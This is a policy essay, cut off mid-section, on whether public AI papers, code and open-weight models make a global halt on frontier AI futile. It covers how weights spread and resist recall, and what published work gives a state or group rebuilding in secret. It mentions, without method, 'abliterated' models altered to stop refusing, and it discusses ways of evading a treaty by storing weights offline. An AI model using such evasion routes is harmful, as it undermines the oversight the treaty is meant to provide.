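# The irreversible spread of published AI research and open-weight models

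## What has been made public, and the argument that restraint is therefore pointless

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these systems, but much of the knowledge behind them is public. Researchers have described the main methods in papers, programmers have put training software online for free, and several developers have released finished models for anyone to download.

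Some researchers want governments to agree to halt the development of more capable AI while allowing existing systems to stay in use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Any such treaty has to deal with reconstitution, the rebuilding of frontier AI development after a halt. A common objection is that almost anyone could rebuild from what is already public, so leading states would gain nothing by holding back.

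### The ingredients of frontier AI

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means running the network on examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the output improves. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Training a frontier model requires chips, algorithms, data and skilled people, and it produces a set of weights that can be used to help build the next model.

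Chips are physical goods that cannot be downloaded. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty, frontier development takes thousands of specialised chips from a narrow supply chain: Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML builds.

Algorithms are the procedures for building and training the network, and a paper or a computer program can convey them completely. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so they can partly substitute for chips. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls about threefold each year.

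Data can be copied too, though developers often withhold their training data for competitive reasons or to protect privacy. Weights are a large file and, unlike data, they hold the result of computation that someone else has already paid for, so a person who downloads them can run the model without repeating the training.

Frontier AI research also requires skilled people, who cannot be posted online as papers and code can. Papers and code convey some of what an experienced engineer knows, but how much they leave out is disputed. Scher and colleagues estimate that "likely only thousands or tens of thousands" of people can contribute to frontier research.

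### Papers, code, weights and fully open models

Developers use the word "open" for very different things. The oldest form of openness is the research paper. In 2017 a group at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. Scher and colleagues quote an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Anyone who could read the paper could use the idea. But a paper only describes an idea, so readers still have to write the software, find the data and run the training.

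Open-source code removes part of that work. Nvidia's Megatron-LM, for instance, is a free software library for training language models across many chips at once, which involves a lot of awkward engineering. The library does not include a trained model or the chips to train one.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the finished model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Users can run such a model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new material to change its behaviour. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users cannot reproduce the model from scratch if the developer withholds the training data and code. They therefore object to calling such models "open source", a term that in science and software traditionally implies that everything needed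 to rebuild the thing is available. A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a partner controls, and users only send it requests.

Fully open models meet the stricter standard. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, releases its OLMo language models with the weights, the training code and the training data. Someone with enough chips could repeat the whole process and check the result against the original. A rebuilder (any state, company or group that attempts reconstitution) can learn more from this kind of release than from any other, though full instructions for reproducing one model may not be enough to build a much better one.

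### What a halt would look like

The word "halt" covers more than one proposal. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use it for a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems, and they call the legal and technical infrastructure that states would need beforehand the "Off Switch". The later draft treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but would let people keep using the AI they have.

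Under that draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition and ask all other states to join. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, with American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster would have to keep them at declared, monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025 and make up roughly the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. States would also restrict some research, including research into more efficient training methods, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Without these research restrictions, improving algorithms would let people do more and more with the computation still allowed.

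The chip limit restricts how quickly an unmonitored cluster could reach the training limits. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train either of them again from scratch.

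The strict treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would not remove released models from circulation. They counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, and they concede that where developers have released the weights, it is "not feasible to prevent people from using them". They expect much published AI to remain in private hands, so their draft caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP, because they think states can still stop large modifications.

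### The argument in numbered steps

The case against restraint starts from the research and model weights that are already public. Its central term is reconstitution capacity, an actor's ability to reach a stated level of AI capability within a stated time after deciding to rebuild. Restraint is worthwhile, as the term is used here, if it leaves the leading states better off than continuing would have.

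1. No one can recall what researchers and developers have published.
2. Public material contains most of what a rebuilder needs to rebuild frontier AI.
3. Whatever is missing is within reach of many actors.

   *So reconstitution capacity is effectively universal.*

4. Restraint by leading states pays only if others cannot rebuild.

   *So restraint pays nothing.*

The argument is valid, meaning that anyone who accepts all the premises has to accept the conclusion. To reach a given capability level by a given deadline, an actor needs a set of resources and the skill to put them together. Some of what the actor needs is public, and by premise 1 it stays public after a halt. By premise 3, the rest is within reach of many actors, so those actors can obtain everything they need to rebuild. "Effectively universal" must therefore mean that many actors can rebuild, even if most of the world's states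 and companies never could. By premise 4, restraint is worthwhile only if others cannot rebuild, so it follows that restraint is not worthwhile.

The conclusion follows without premise 2, because premise 3 covers whatever is missing, however much that is. But premise 2 makes premise 3 believable. If only a tenth of the list were public, few people would grant that many actors could find the rest.

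The argument also requires premises 3 and 4 to be true for the same level and the same deadline. Suppose many actors could match a 2025 model within ten years, and restraint is worthless only when others can reach the newest frontier within one year. Both claims could be true, but they wouldn't show that restraint is worthless.

Premise 4 is a stronger claim than it looks, because it gives no value to a halt's delaying everyone else by several years if they still arrive before the chosen deadline. One reason someone might accept this is the "unilateralist's curse", which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies to AI development. When several actors can each take a dangerous step alone, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone, however cautious the others are.

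### Who reasons this way

The familiar, shorter form of the argument is that if we stop, someone else will build it. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, has said he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has come closest to making the long form of this argument. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes the formula for building powerful AI as "incredibly simple", so simple that such systems almost emerge by themselves from data and raw computation. He treats stopping as untenable, partly because of this simplicity and partly because authoritarian countries would continue if democratic ones stopped, and there would be no meaningful way to enforce a deal on them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the passage in *On The Adolescence of Technology*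 under the heading "Oh Well Back To Racing".

Amodei has since moved some way towards restraint. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress, while repeating that not building AI either forgoes its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". This position is narrower than the numbered argument, because if restraint achieves nothing, there is no reason to slow down either. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, the journalist Elliot Leavy (2026) objected even to the slowdown.

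Others apply the reasoning to companies. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argued that if the leading companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up and the industry would take more risk. The writer Scott Alexander has made a related argument against companies stopping alone. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, according to a reply quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes Alexander's fallback plan, in which safety-minded companies build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safer. Buterin rejects this plan as functionally the same as one for national dominance.

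Some people share the worry about rivals but still argue for restraint. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that without global enforcement the next closest actor would undermine a US–China deal, likely in a couple of years. They conclude that a halt must cover every country. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, also considers the American lead too short for a domestic slowdown to be enough, and wants an immediate pause in AI research and development as a first step towards a deal with China. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a company that pauses alone, provided it resumes training if nobody follows. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds Amodei's fears about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" but agrees that the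 United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

Nearly all of these writers have in mind rivals who are already at work and would keep going. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents that situation, which it goes on to dispute, as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. An agreement that both sides can check and enforce is a known remedy for such a dilemma. The argument from published knowledge is more troublesome because it would still apply after such an agreement. The United States and China could sign a treaty, keep it and verify each other's compliance, and a third government could still start later from the papers, code and weights that were public on the day they signed.

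## Why released weights and papers cannot be recalled

Premise 1 is that no one can recall what researchers and developers have published. "Recall" could mean deletion, suppression or obsolescence. Deletion would mean destroying every copy, including those on offline drives. Suppression would leave copies in place but make them hard to find or use, for example by forbidding websites to host them. Obsolescence would happen without any action against the copies, as newer systems overtook the published material until there was little reason to rebuild from it.

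The argument requires only that a rebuilder can still get the material when they need it. One intact copy is enough if the rebuilder can get to it. Only complete deletion would therefore stop a rebuilder who searches hard, though partial suppression might still stop some others.

### How copies spread

Most open-weight models are first posted on Hugging Face, an American website where anyone can download them. Download counts are large even for models that few people could run at home. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, which has about 1.1 trillion weights, was listed with 5.35 million downloads. The site counts requests, and one company's servers may fetch the same files many times, so the number of separate holders is unknown but must be far smaller.

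Other companies then put copies on their own servers. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the weights of its larger Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026. That day, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers offering it through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to a company that hosts the model they want. From this point the original developer has lost control of the weights. *Background*, a chapter of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), explains that a platform can remove the weights, but people who have already downloaded them can share them by other means.

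Released weights can spread through BitTorrent, a system for sharing files directly between users' computers. The software splits a file into small pieces, and everyone who downloads a piece can pass it on to others. It checks each piece against a published fingerprint (a short code computed from the data), so users don't have to trust the strangers who supply the pieces. No central server needs to hold the file, and a line of text called a magnet link is enough to find the people who have it. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises magnet links to open models that "can never be taken down". Even if a link survives, however, a download fails once nobody online has the missing pieces.

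Volunteers have started to guard against that kind of loss, so far on a small scale. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum, describes a members-only BitTorrent archive that gives four times the usual credit to anyone sharing the last remaining copy of a model. On 30 November 2026 its public catalogue held 33 items totalling about 936 gigabytes, less than K3 alone. Thirty of them belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family, and 23 were "abliterated", meaning altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Volunteers are not a dependable archive for the largest models, and hosting companies, laboratories and governments are more likely to hold lasting copies of those.

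Users also make altered copies. Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which loses some accuracy. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* is a quantized version of K3 that takes up about 965 gigabytes. Anyone with the original weights and eight of Nvidia's H200 chips can repeat the conversion in 35 to 40 minutes. QuantTrio reports no formal benchmark results for this version, so it is unclear how much quality is lost, and nobody can recover the full original from it. Other users modify models to suppress refusals, a process called abliteration. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel count hundreds of abliterated versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Each altered file has a new fingerprint, so a filter that looks only for the original files would miss it.

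Finally, people can store the files offline. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot stores most of them at 4 bits each:

2.8 × 10^12 weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The download for Moonshot's K3 is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison, so it fits on an ordinary 2-terabyte external drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, it takes about three and a half hours. The owner can then unplug the drive and put it in a drawer, where it uses no power and sends no traffic. Inspectors can look for a large data centre by its electricity use and heat, but an unplugged drive gives off no comparable signs.

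### Attempts to take models back

In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers it approved case by case. Early the next month, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread by torrent. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called LLaMA the most powerful language model then available to the public. One user proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page.

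Meta tried to contain the leak. A contractor for Meta asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a tool for downloading the models, in a *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* dated 20 March 2023. GitHub applied the request to all 403 repositories in the tool's network of copies. Meta also asked Hugging Face to take down a page. A Hugging Face staff member, osanseviero, posted that request publicly in *Legal issue(s)* and invited both sides to comment.

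These requests did not affect the torrents or remove every copy from Hugging Face. In February 2025, huggyllama's *llama-7b*, an unofficial copy of the smallest LLaMA model, recorded 193,615 downloads in a month. An unofficial copy of the largest, *LLaMA 1 65B GGUF*, was still on the site in September 2026. Both pages carry a notice that only people granted access by Meta should use the files, but this does little to stop others from downloading them.

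Still, the case is better evidence of how fast weights spread than of how well a determined campaign could remove them. Meta released LLaMA's successor for general download in July 2023, after which it had little reason to keep chasing copies of the older model. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal drew a stronger conclusion in a letter that June, writing that models like LLaMA, once released, "will always be available to bad actors" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After ‘Leak’*, 2023).

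In December 2023, the French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model by posting a torrent link. NTIA cites this release as an example of distribution that no single party controls. Mistral could not have stopped the downloads by closing its own servers the next day.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, then deleted it within hours because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded the model in those hours and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, a hosting company that had already put the model online for customers, kept it available as an experimental model and published its own test results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

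In the other case, Microsoft released a speech generator on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later, it removed the code because it had found people using the tool in ways it had not intended, according to the project page, *VibeVoice* (2025). By then, users had saved both the code and the largest version of the model. *VibeVoice-Large*, a copy of another user's copy, was on Hugging Face in August 2026.

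No government in these cases outlawed possession of the files or searched for them. Many people also wanted these models, whereas unpopular material does disappear. GitHub told NTIA that even for content posted publicly "the default state is obscurity". If a developer deletes a little-used model that nobody else has saved, it is gone. The models most useful for rebuilding frontier AI are less likely to be lost this way, since they are also the ones people copy most.

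### A model that its developer could switch off

Unlike released weights, a closed model can be withdrawn, as happened in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June requiring it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) explain in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. They describe the directive as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips.

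Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It called the order a misunderstanding and objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The government later relented. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported that access would begin to return on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

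The shutdown worked because customers never had the weights. When Anthropic's servers stopped responding, customers had only the text and code the models had already produced. In the terms used above, this was suppression rather than deletion, because Anthropic still had the weights and so could restore the service.

On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Z.ai must have been preparing the release before the American order of 12 June, so Graylin and Rosenwasser seem to overstate their case when they treat it as a deliberate reply, though the timing certainly suited Z.ai's marketing. If the US government had wanted GLM-5.2 withdrawn a week later, no company could have withdrawn it as Anthropic did Fable 5.

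### Why papers are harder to recall than weights

A research paper with figures might take up two megabytes, so K3 is nearly 800,000 times larger. Libraries, email archives and old laptops hold copies of the well-known papers. Papers are hard to withdraw partly because the files are small, but mostly because someone who has understood a paper can remember its main idea and write it down again. Nobody can memorise the 2.8 trillion numbers in K3's weights.

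The transformer, published in 2017, is an example of a method that cannot be recalled. Its central operation, attention, compares each word or word fragment in a text with others and uses the results to set how much each one influences the rest of the calculation. A graduate student in machine learning can write the core of this in a few lines of code, and many have done so as coursework. Even if a government removed every copy of the paper, these people would still know how attention works.

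Other published material also preserves ideas from papers. Software that runs an open-weight model must implement the model's design. K3's public documentation, which QuantTrio reproduces, specifies 93 layers and 896 "experts" (specialised sub-networks), 16 of which process any given piece of text. Language models are also trained on scientific writing. If a government destroyed every machine-learning paper but missed one copy of K3, whoever held that copy could prompt it for explanations of much of what the papers contained.

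People remember ideas better than details. A researcher who reconstructs a method after ten years may remember why it works but not the exact settings that made it work well, and would then have to find them again by experiment.

### What a ban could still do

The best objection to premise 1 is that deletion is the wrong test, because laws can have large effects without removing every illegal gun or pirated film. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) makes this case for open-weight models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants compulsory safety reviews and a ban on models that fail them. To the complaint that anyone could download a banned model, he answers that most people would have to get it from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run it on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft,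 and that a US ban can reach those services.

Large models need powerful hardware. Even QuantTrio's compressed K3 takes up a whole server with eight H200s, so most people who use K3 depend on someone else's hardware. NTIA observes that large, heavily used models are more likely to rely on commercial data centres, which affects how well takedown requests can work. Graylin and Rosenwasser put Chinese open-weight models at roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter in 2026. An order to hosting companies could affect much of that usage very quickly.

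Hugging Face, the main platform, has done little to suppress copies, so their abundance today does not show that suppression would fail. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that in July the site held more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. The site took down one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks and left many others up. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which Stokel-Walker also reports, could give the US government more influence over the site, since Nvidia already needs its approval for some chip exports.

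According to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, the Trump administration was reportedly weighing an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

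Such a ban could make a model rare in ordinary use. Businesses would drop it for fear of prosecution, hosts would stop offering it, and fewer programmers would maintain the software that runs it. MacCarthy concedes that offshore facilities are the weak point and wants cooperation with China to address it. If the two governments did cooperate, perhaps as part of a halt, they could enforce the ban on much of the world's commercial hosting.

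It is much less clear that any of this would hinder a state rebuilding in secret. Such a state can download the files before the ban takes effect, store them and run them later on its own machines, without needing Hugging Face or a rented server. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so a server with eight H200s has only about half the computing power at which the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require owners to declare their chips.

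Suppression would cause more trouble for a state that had not planned ahead. Its agents would have to find a holder willing to break the law, and risk exposure in the search. They would also have to check that the seller had not tampered with the weights. They could do this with a trustworthy record of the original fingerprints, which are only 64 characters long in the common SHA-256 format, but the record would have to come from somewhere other than the seller. The *LibreAGI* post raises the same problem about the archive's digital signatures, because users get the key for checking them from the archive itself. An intelligence service could probably manage all of this, but a small company might not, and it would also have to rent or hide the hardware.

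So premise 1 holds for governments in the sense that the argument requires, but it is weaker for companies and private groups that decide late. Suppression therefore mainly weakens premise 3, which requires that *many* actors can obtain everything.

### Waiting for published material to become obsolete

Published models lose value even if nobody tries to remove them. LLaMA was the most powerful public language model in March 2023, but in September 2026 the surviving copy of its largest version had just 270 downloads in a month. That copy is in only one file format, so the figure understates total interest, but there is little reason to use a 2023 model when much better ones are free. Papers lose value more slowly because later methods build on them, as they have on the transformer.

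Models become obsolete only as newer systems arrive, which a halt is meant to prevent. Under an effective halt, K3 would stay as close to the frontier as it was on the halt's first day. If restrictions on research also worked, the published training methods would not be replaced by better ones. This is awkward for supporters of a halt, because its success would keep the released weights and papers useful to anyone trying to rebuild.

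Continuing development does not obviously solve the problem, though. Without a halt, K3 becomes obsolete because someone has built a more capable system. If developers publish that system's weights too, anyone rebuilding later can start from a more capable model than K3.

### If every government ordered deletion

Suppose every government went well beyond a halt and ordered its citizens, companies and agencies to destroy all copies of K3 and all papers on how to build such models. If 10,000 separate parties each held a complete copy of K3 and 99 percent of them obeyed (both figures are invented for illustration), 100 copies would remain.

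Suppose 100 copies remain. Some will disappear each year as drives fail, owners lose interest or the police find the copies. If a fraction *p* of the remaining copies disappears every year and nobody makes new ones, the expected number after *t* years is 100 × (1 − *p*)^*t*.

After one year, a loss rate of 10 percent would leave 90 of 100 copies, and a rate of 30 percent would leave 70. Hosting sites and commercial clouds would have stopped offering K3, and most former users would have moved on. Engineers would remember nearly everything they knew before the order, and most of the servers that ran K3 would still work. A government that had kept a copy in breach of the order could start using it within days, and other governments would have no reliable way to check that it had not.

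After five years, 59 copies would remain at the lower loss rate and 17 at the higher. The software would have begun to age. QuantTrio's version of K3, for example, requires particular releases of several programs, and QuantTrio has tested it only on H200s. Many researchers would have changed professions, though they could still teach the main ideas to a new team. K3 would work as well as it did in 2026, and if no one had trained a better model, it would still be among the most capable in the world.

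After twenty years, about 12 copies would remain at the lower rate. At the higher rate, the expected number falls below one, and the chance that any copy survives is about 8 percent. Neglect and policing together could then come close to deleting every copy, provided every remaining holder was careless.

A single careful holder can make losing the weights unlikely. Suppose a government agency keeps three copies of K3's weights on separate drives. Each drive has an independent 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, and at the end of the year the agency replaces any failed drive by copying one that still works. The chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a thousand, or about 2 percent over twenty years. The agency would need new software to run the model on whatever chips it had by then. Its older engineers would remember how transformers work and could teach the younger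 ones, who could also learn from K3 once it was running.

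## What papers and code give someone rebuilding frontier AI

A rebuilder can still find published papers and code after a halt, so premise 2 depends on how much useful material they contain. Someone with only papers and code must train a model from scratch. The papers can make this cheaper by showing how to train with less computation and by sparing the rebuilder some of the research.

### What a paper contains and what code adds

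A paper on a new training method usually explains the idea, reports experiments comparing it with older methods, and lists settings that worked, such as the number of layers in the network and how far to adjust the weights at each step. The experiments may be more useful to a rebuilder than the idea. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that, according to practitioners, many ideas that do well in small experiments fail to help larger models. A rebuilder who reads which methods Meta used in Llama 3, or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, can avoid many of those failures.

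The 2017 transformer paper is a good example of how much one publication can contribute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 7.2, though the uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent range from 3.3 to 45.7. Using test results for about 230 language models, 103 of them transformers, they fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its amount of training text and its date, then added a term for whether the model was a transformer. Transformers had about 4.6 percent less avoidable error. Because error falls slowly as computation grows, an older kind of network would have needed several times as much computation to make up that difference.

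Ho and colleagues put the saving from all better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 at a factor of about 22,000. Savings of this kind multiply, so the transformer's share is a ratio of logarithms:

ln 7.2 ÷ ln 22,000 ≈ 0.20, and 0.20 × 9 years ≈ 1.8 years.

This is where the figure of about two years of progress comes from. Anyone who read the paper in 2017 gained that progress without doing the research themselves.

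Code supplies details that a paper leaves out, because a working program has to specify every step, including those the researchers found too dull to describe or forgot to mention. Code also saves engineering work, as Megatron-LM does for training across many chips.

Some practical skills never get written down, such as recognising from a few hours of odd measurements that a large training run is going wrong. Anyone rebuilding frontier AI has to hire people with these skills or let their own staff learn them through expensive mistakes.

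### Inventing methods with a few chips

A rebuilder has to invent methods where the public record has gaps. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much hardware inventing them takes. It lists 36 pretraining innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models those two build on. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, Barnett went back to the original paper, added up the FLOP used to train every model, including comparison runs, and worked out the speed of the hardware.

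About half of the innovations needed no more hardware than eight H100s, and about half would still have been possible under a cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight P100s, a much slower Nvidia chip. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and a cluster of that size could repeat all of the transformer paper's training in under an hour.

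A quarter of the innovations required almost no computation, because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and can be checked without training a whole model. Some still require many chips for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a technique for splitting a model's memory needs across chips, required hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

These results weaken the case for trying to stop research by controlling chips. Scher calls a cluster of eight H100s "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. Barnett concludes that caps on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

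The true requirements may be higher, because Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported. That leaves out failed attempts, much of the later work to confirm that a method helps in a large model, and all the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But researchers with few chips would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner, so the reported amounts aren't strict minimums.

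The requirements are also rising. The FLOP used by innovations that needed significant computation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware capacity across the whole catalogue grew about 2.1-fold a year. If these trends continued, the median innovation of 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s. The methods a rebuilder is missing are likely to be among the newest, so the average over all 36 innovations probably understates how hard the task would be.

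### Methods that help mainly at large scale

A method that someone can invent on eight chips may bring only a modest benefit at that scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated where the 22,000-fold saving came from. They took a small transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computation it needed to reach the same error. Most improvements cut computation by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains would give a 21.7-fold saving over an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, but combining the improvements gave a 7.9-fold saving.

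They then trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size and compared how fast each kind improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to larger models put the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold at the scale of 2017.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate a total saving of about 3,360-fold over an LSTM at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of this comes from the transformer and DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" result, which corrected earlier advice on how to divide computation between a bigger model and more training text. Both changes are worth more at larger scales, and at 10^16 FLOP the total saving might be only about 20-fold.

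Ho and colleagues' formula gives very different figures for the transformer's advantage, 6.6-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2-fold at 10^25. I would not put much trust in either set of numbers. Ho and colleagues compared models that different teams had trained in different ways. The largest transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments had only 29 million weights, so their figures for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation, and they concede that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. Still, Gundlach and colleagues' experiments were controlled, which makes them better suited to showing whether the advantage grows with scale, and they found that it does.

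For a rebuilder with few chips, the published methods save less computation than the headline figures suggest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once a developer lacks the computation to use them.

But the savings nearly vanish only at tiny scales. Sixteen H100s could perform 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in about nine days, so even an unmonitored cluster could obtain most of the savings that Gundlach and colleagues calculate for 2023. Its owner would be disadvantaged mainly against companies that train with thousands of times more computation, because they would gain even more from the same papers.

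Scale-dependence also makes published evidence more valuable. If a method helps only large models, a researcher with a small cluster may test it, see no benefit and drop it. A rebuilder doesn't face this problem with the transformer, because others have already shown that it works at scale. The rebuilder would have to test an unpublished method at large scale without knowing whether it would work.

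### The attempts to reproduce GPT-3

GPT-3 is a good test case for how much a paper helps other developers reproduce a model. OpenAI described the model in a May 2020 paper but did not release the weights. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, traced how other developers then built similar models.

The study describes several ways that models like GPT-3 spread. Open publication is when the developer releases the model, code or data. Replication is when another team trains a model of the same design from scratch and gets nearly the same performance. Incremental research is when a team changes an existing method slightly and gets a comparable or better result. Two teams can also make the same discovery independently, though this seems to have mattered little for GPT-3. Until May 2022, teams mostly obtained GPT-3-like models through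 incremental research.

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 was published. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3, came after 23 months. EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by the time of the study.

Rethink Priorities identifies access to computation as the main obstacle to rebuilding a frontier model, followed by expertise. Training data was cheap by comparison, and most of the necessary ideas were public. Computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed runs, cost an estimated $49 million, and the core team had 25 people. For Meta's OPT-175B, the estimate was $6 million, and the team had 11 people. Better chips explain much of the drop in cost, but published research and free software, such as the Megatron-LM code Meta's team used, also made the job easier.

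Money could partly replace skill. The study estimated that only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 with a computing budget of about $2 million. With $10 million, a team could have made more mistakes and still succeeded, and about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough.

DeepMind and Google already had the chips and engineers, but they were held back because they did not yet appreciate how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably larger models improved. According to the study, publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up the work of others more than any other factor. No future rebuilder will need persuading that large language models are worth building, so this will not cause delay again.

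The history gives mixed support to premise 2. The ideas were public from the start, as the premise requires, and capable companies used them quickly. But the study reports 85 percent confidence that for two years every publicly known model like GPT-3 came from a well-funded AI company or a partnership that included one. A lack of chips and skills was enough to keep everyone else out.

That barrier has since fallen for GPT-3. Training it took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and the Chinchilla result alone cuts the compute needed for equal performance to about a third. At the rate used above, sixteen H100s could complete that smaller run in roughly ten weeks. The draft treaty would require approval for such a run, but a small group could attempt it in secret and end up with a model equal to the frontier of 2020.

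### The attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek was much more open about R1 in January 2025 than OpenAI had been about GPT-3, releasing the weights and describing the training method. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to reproduce the model and lists what DeepSeek withheld, chiefly the training data and detailed settings.

DeepSeek taught R1 to reason with a method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and a simple program checks which are right. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The strength of each adjustment depends on a number called the advantage:

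advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ group's standard deviation.

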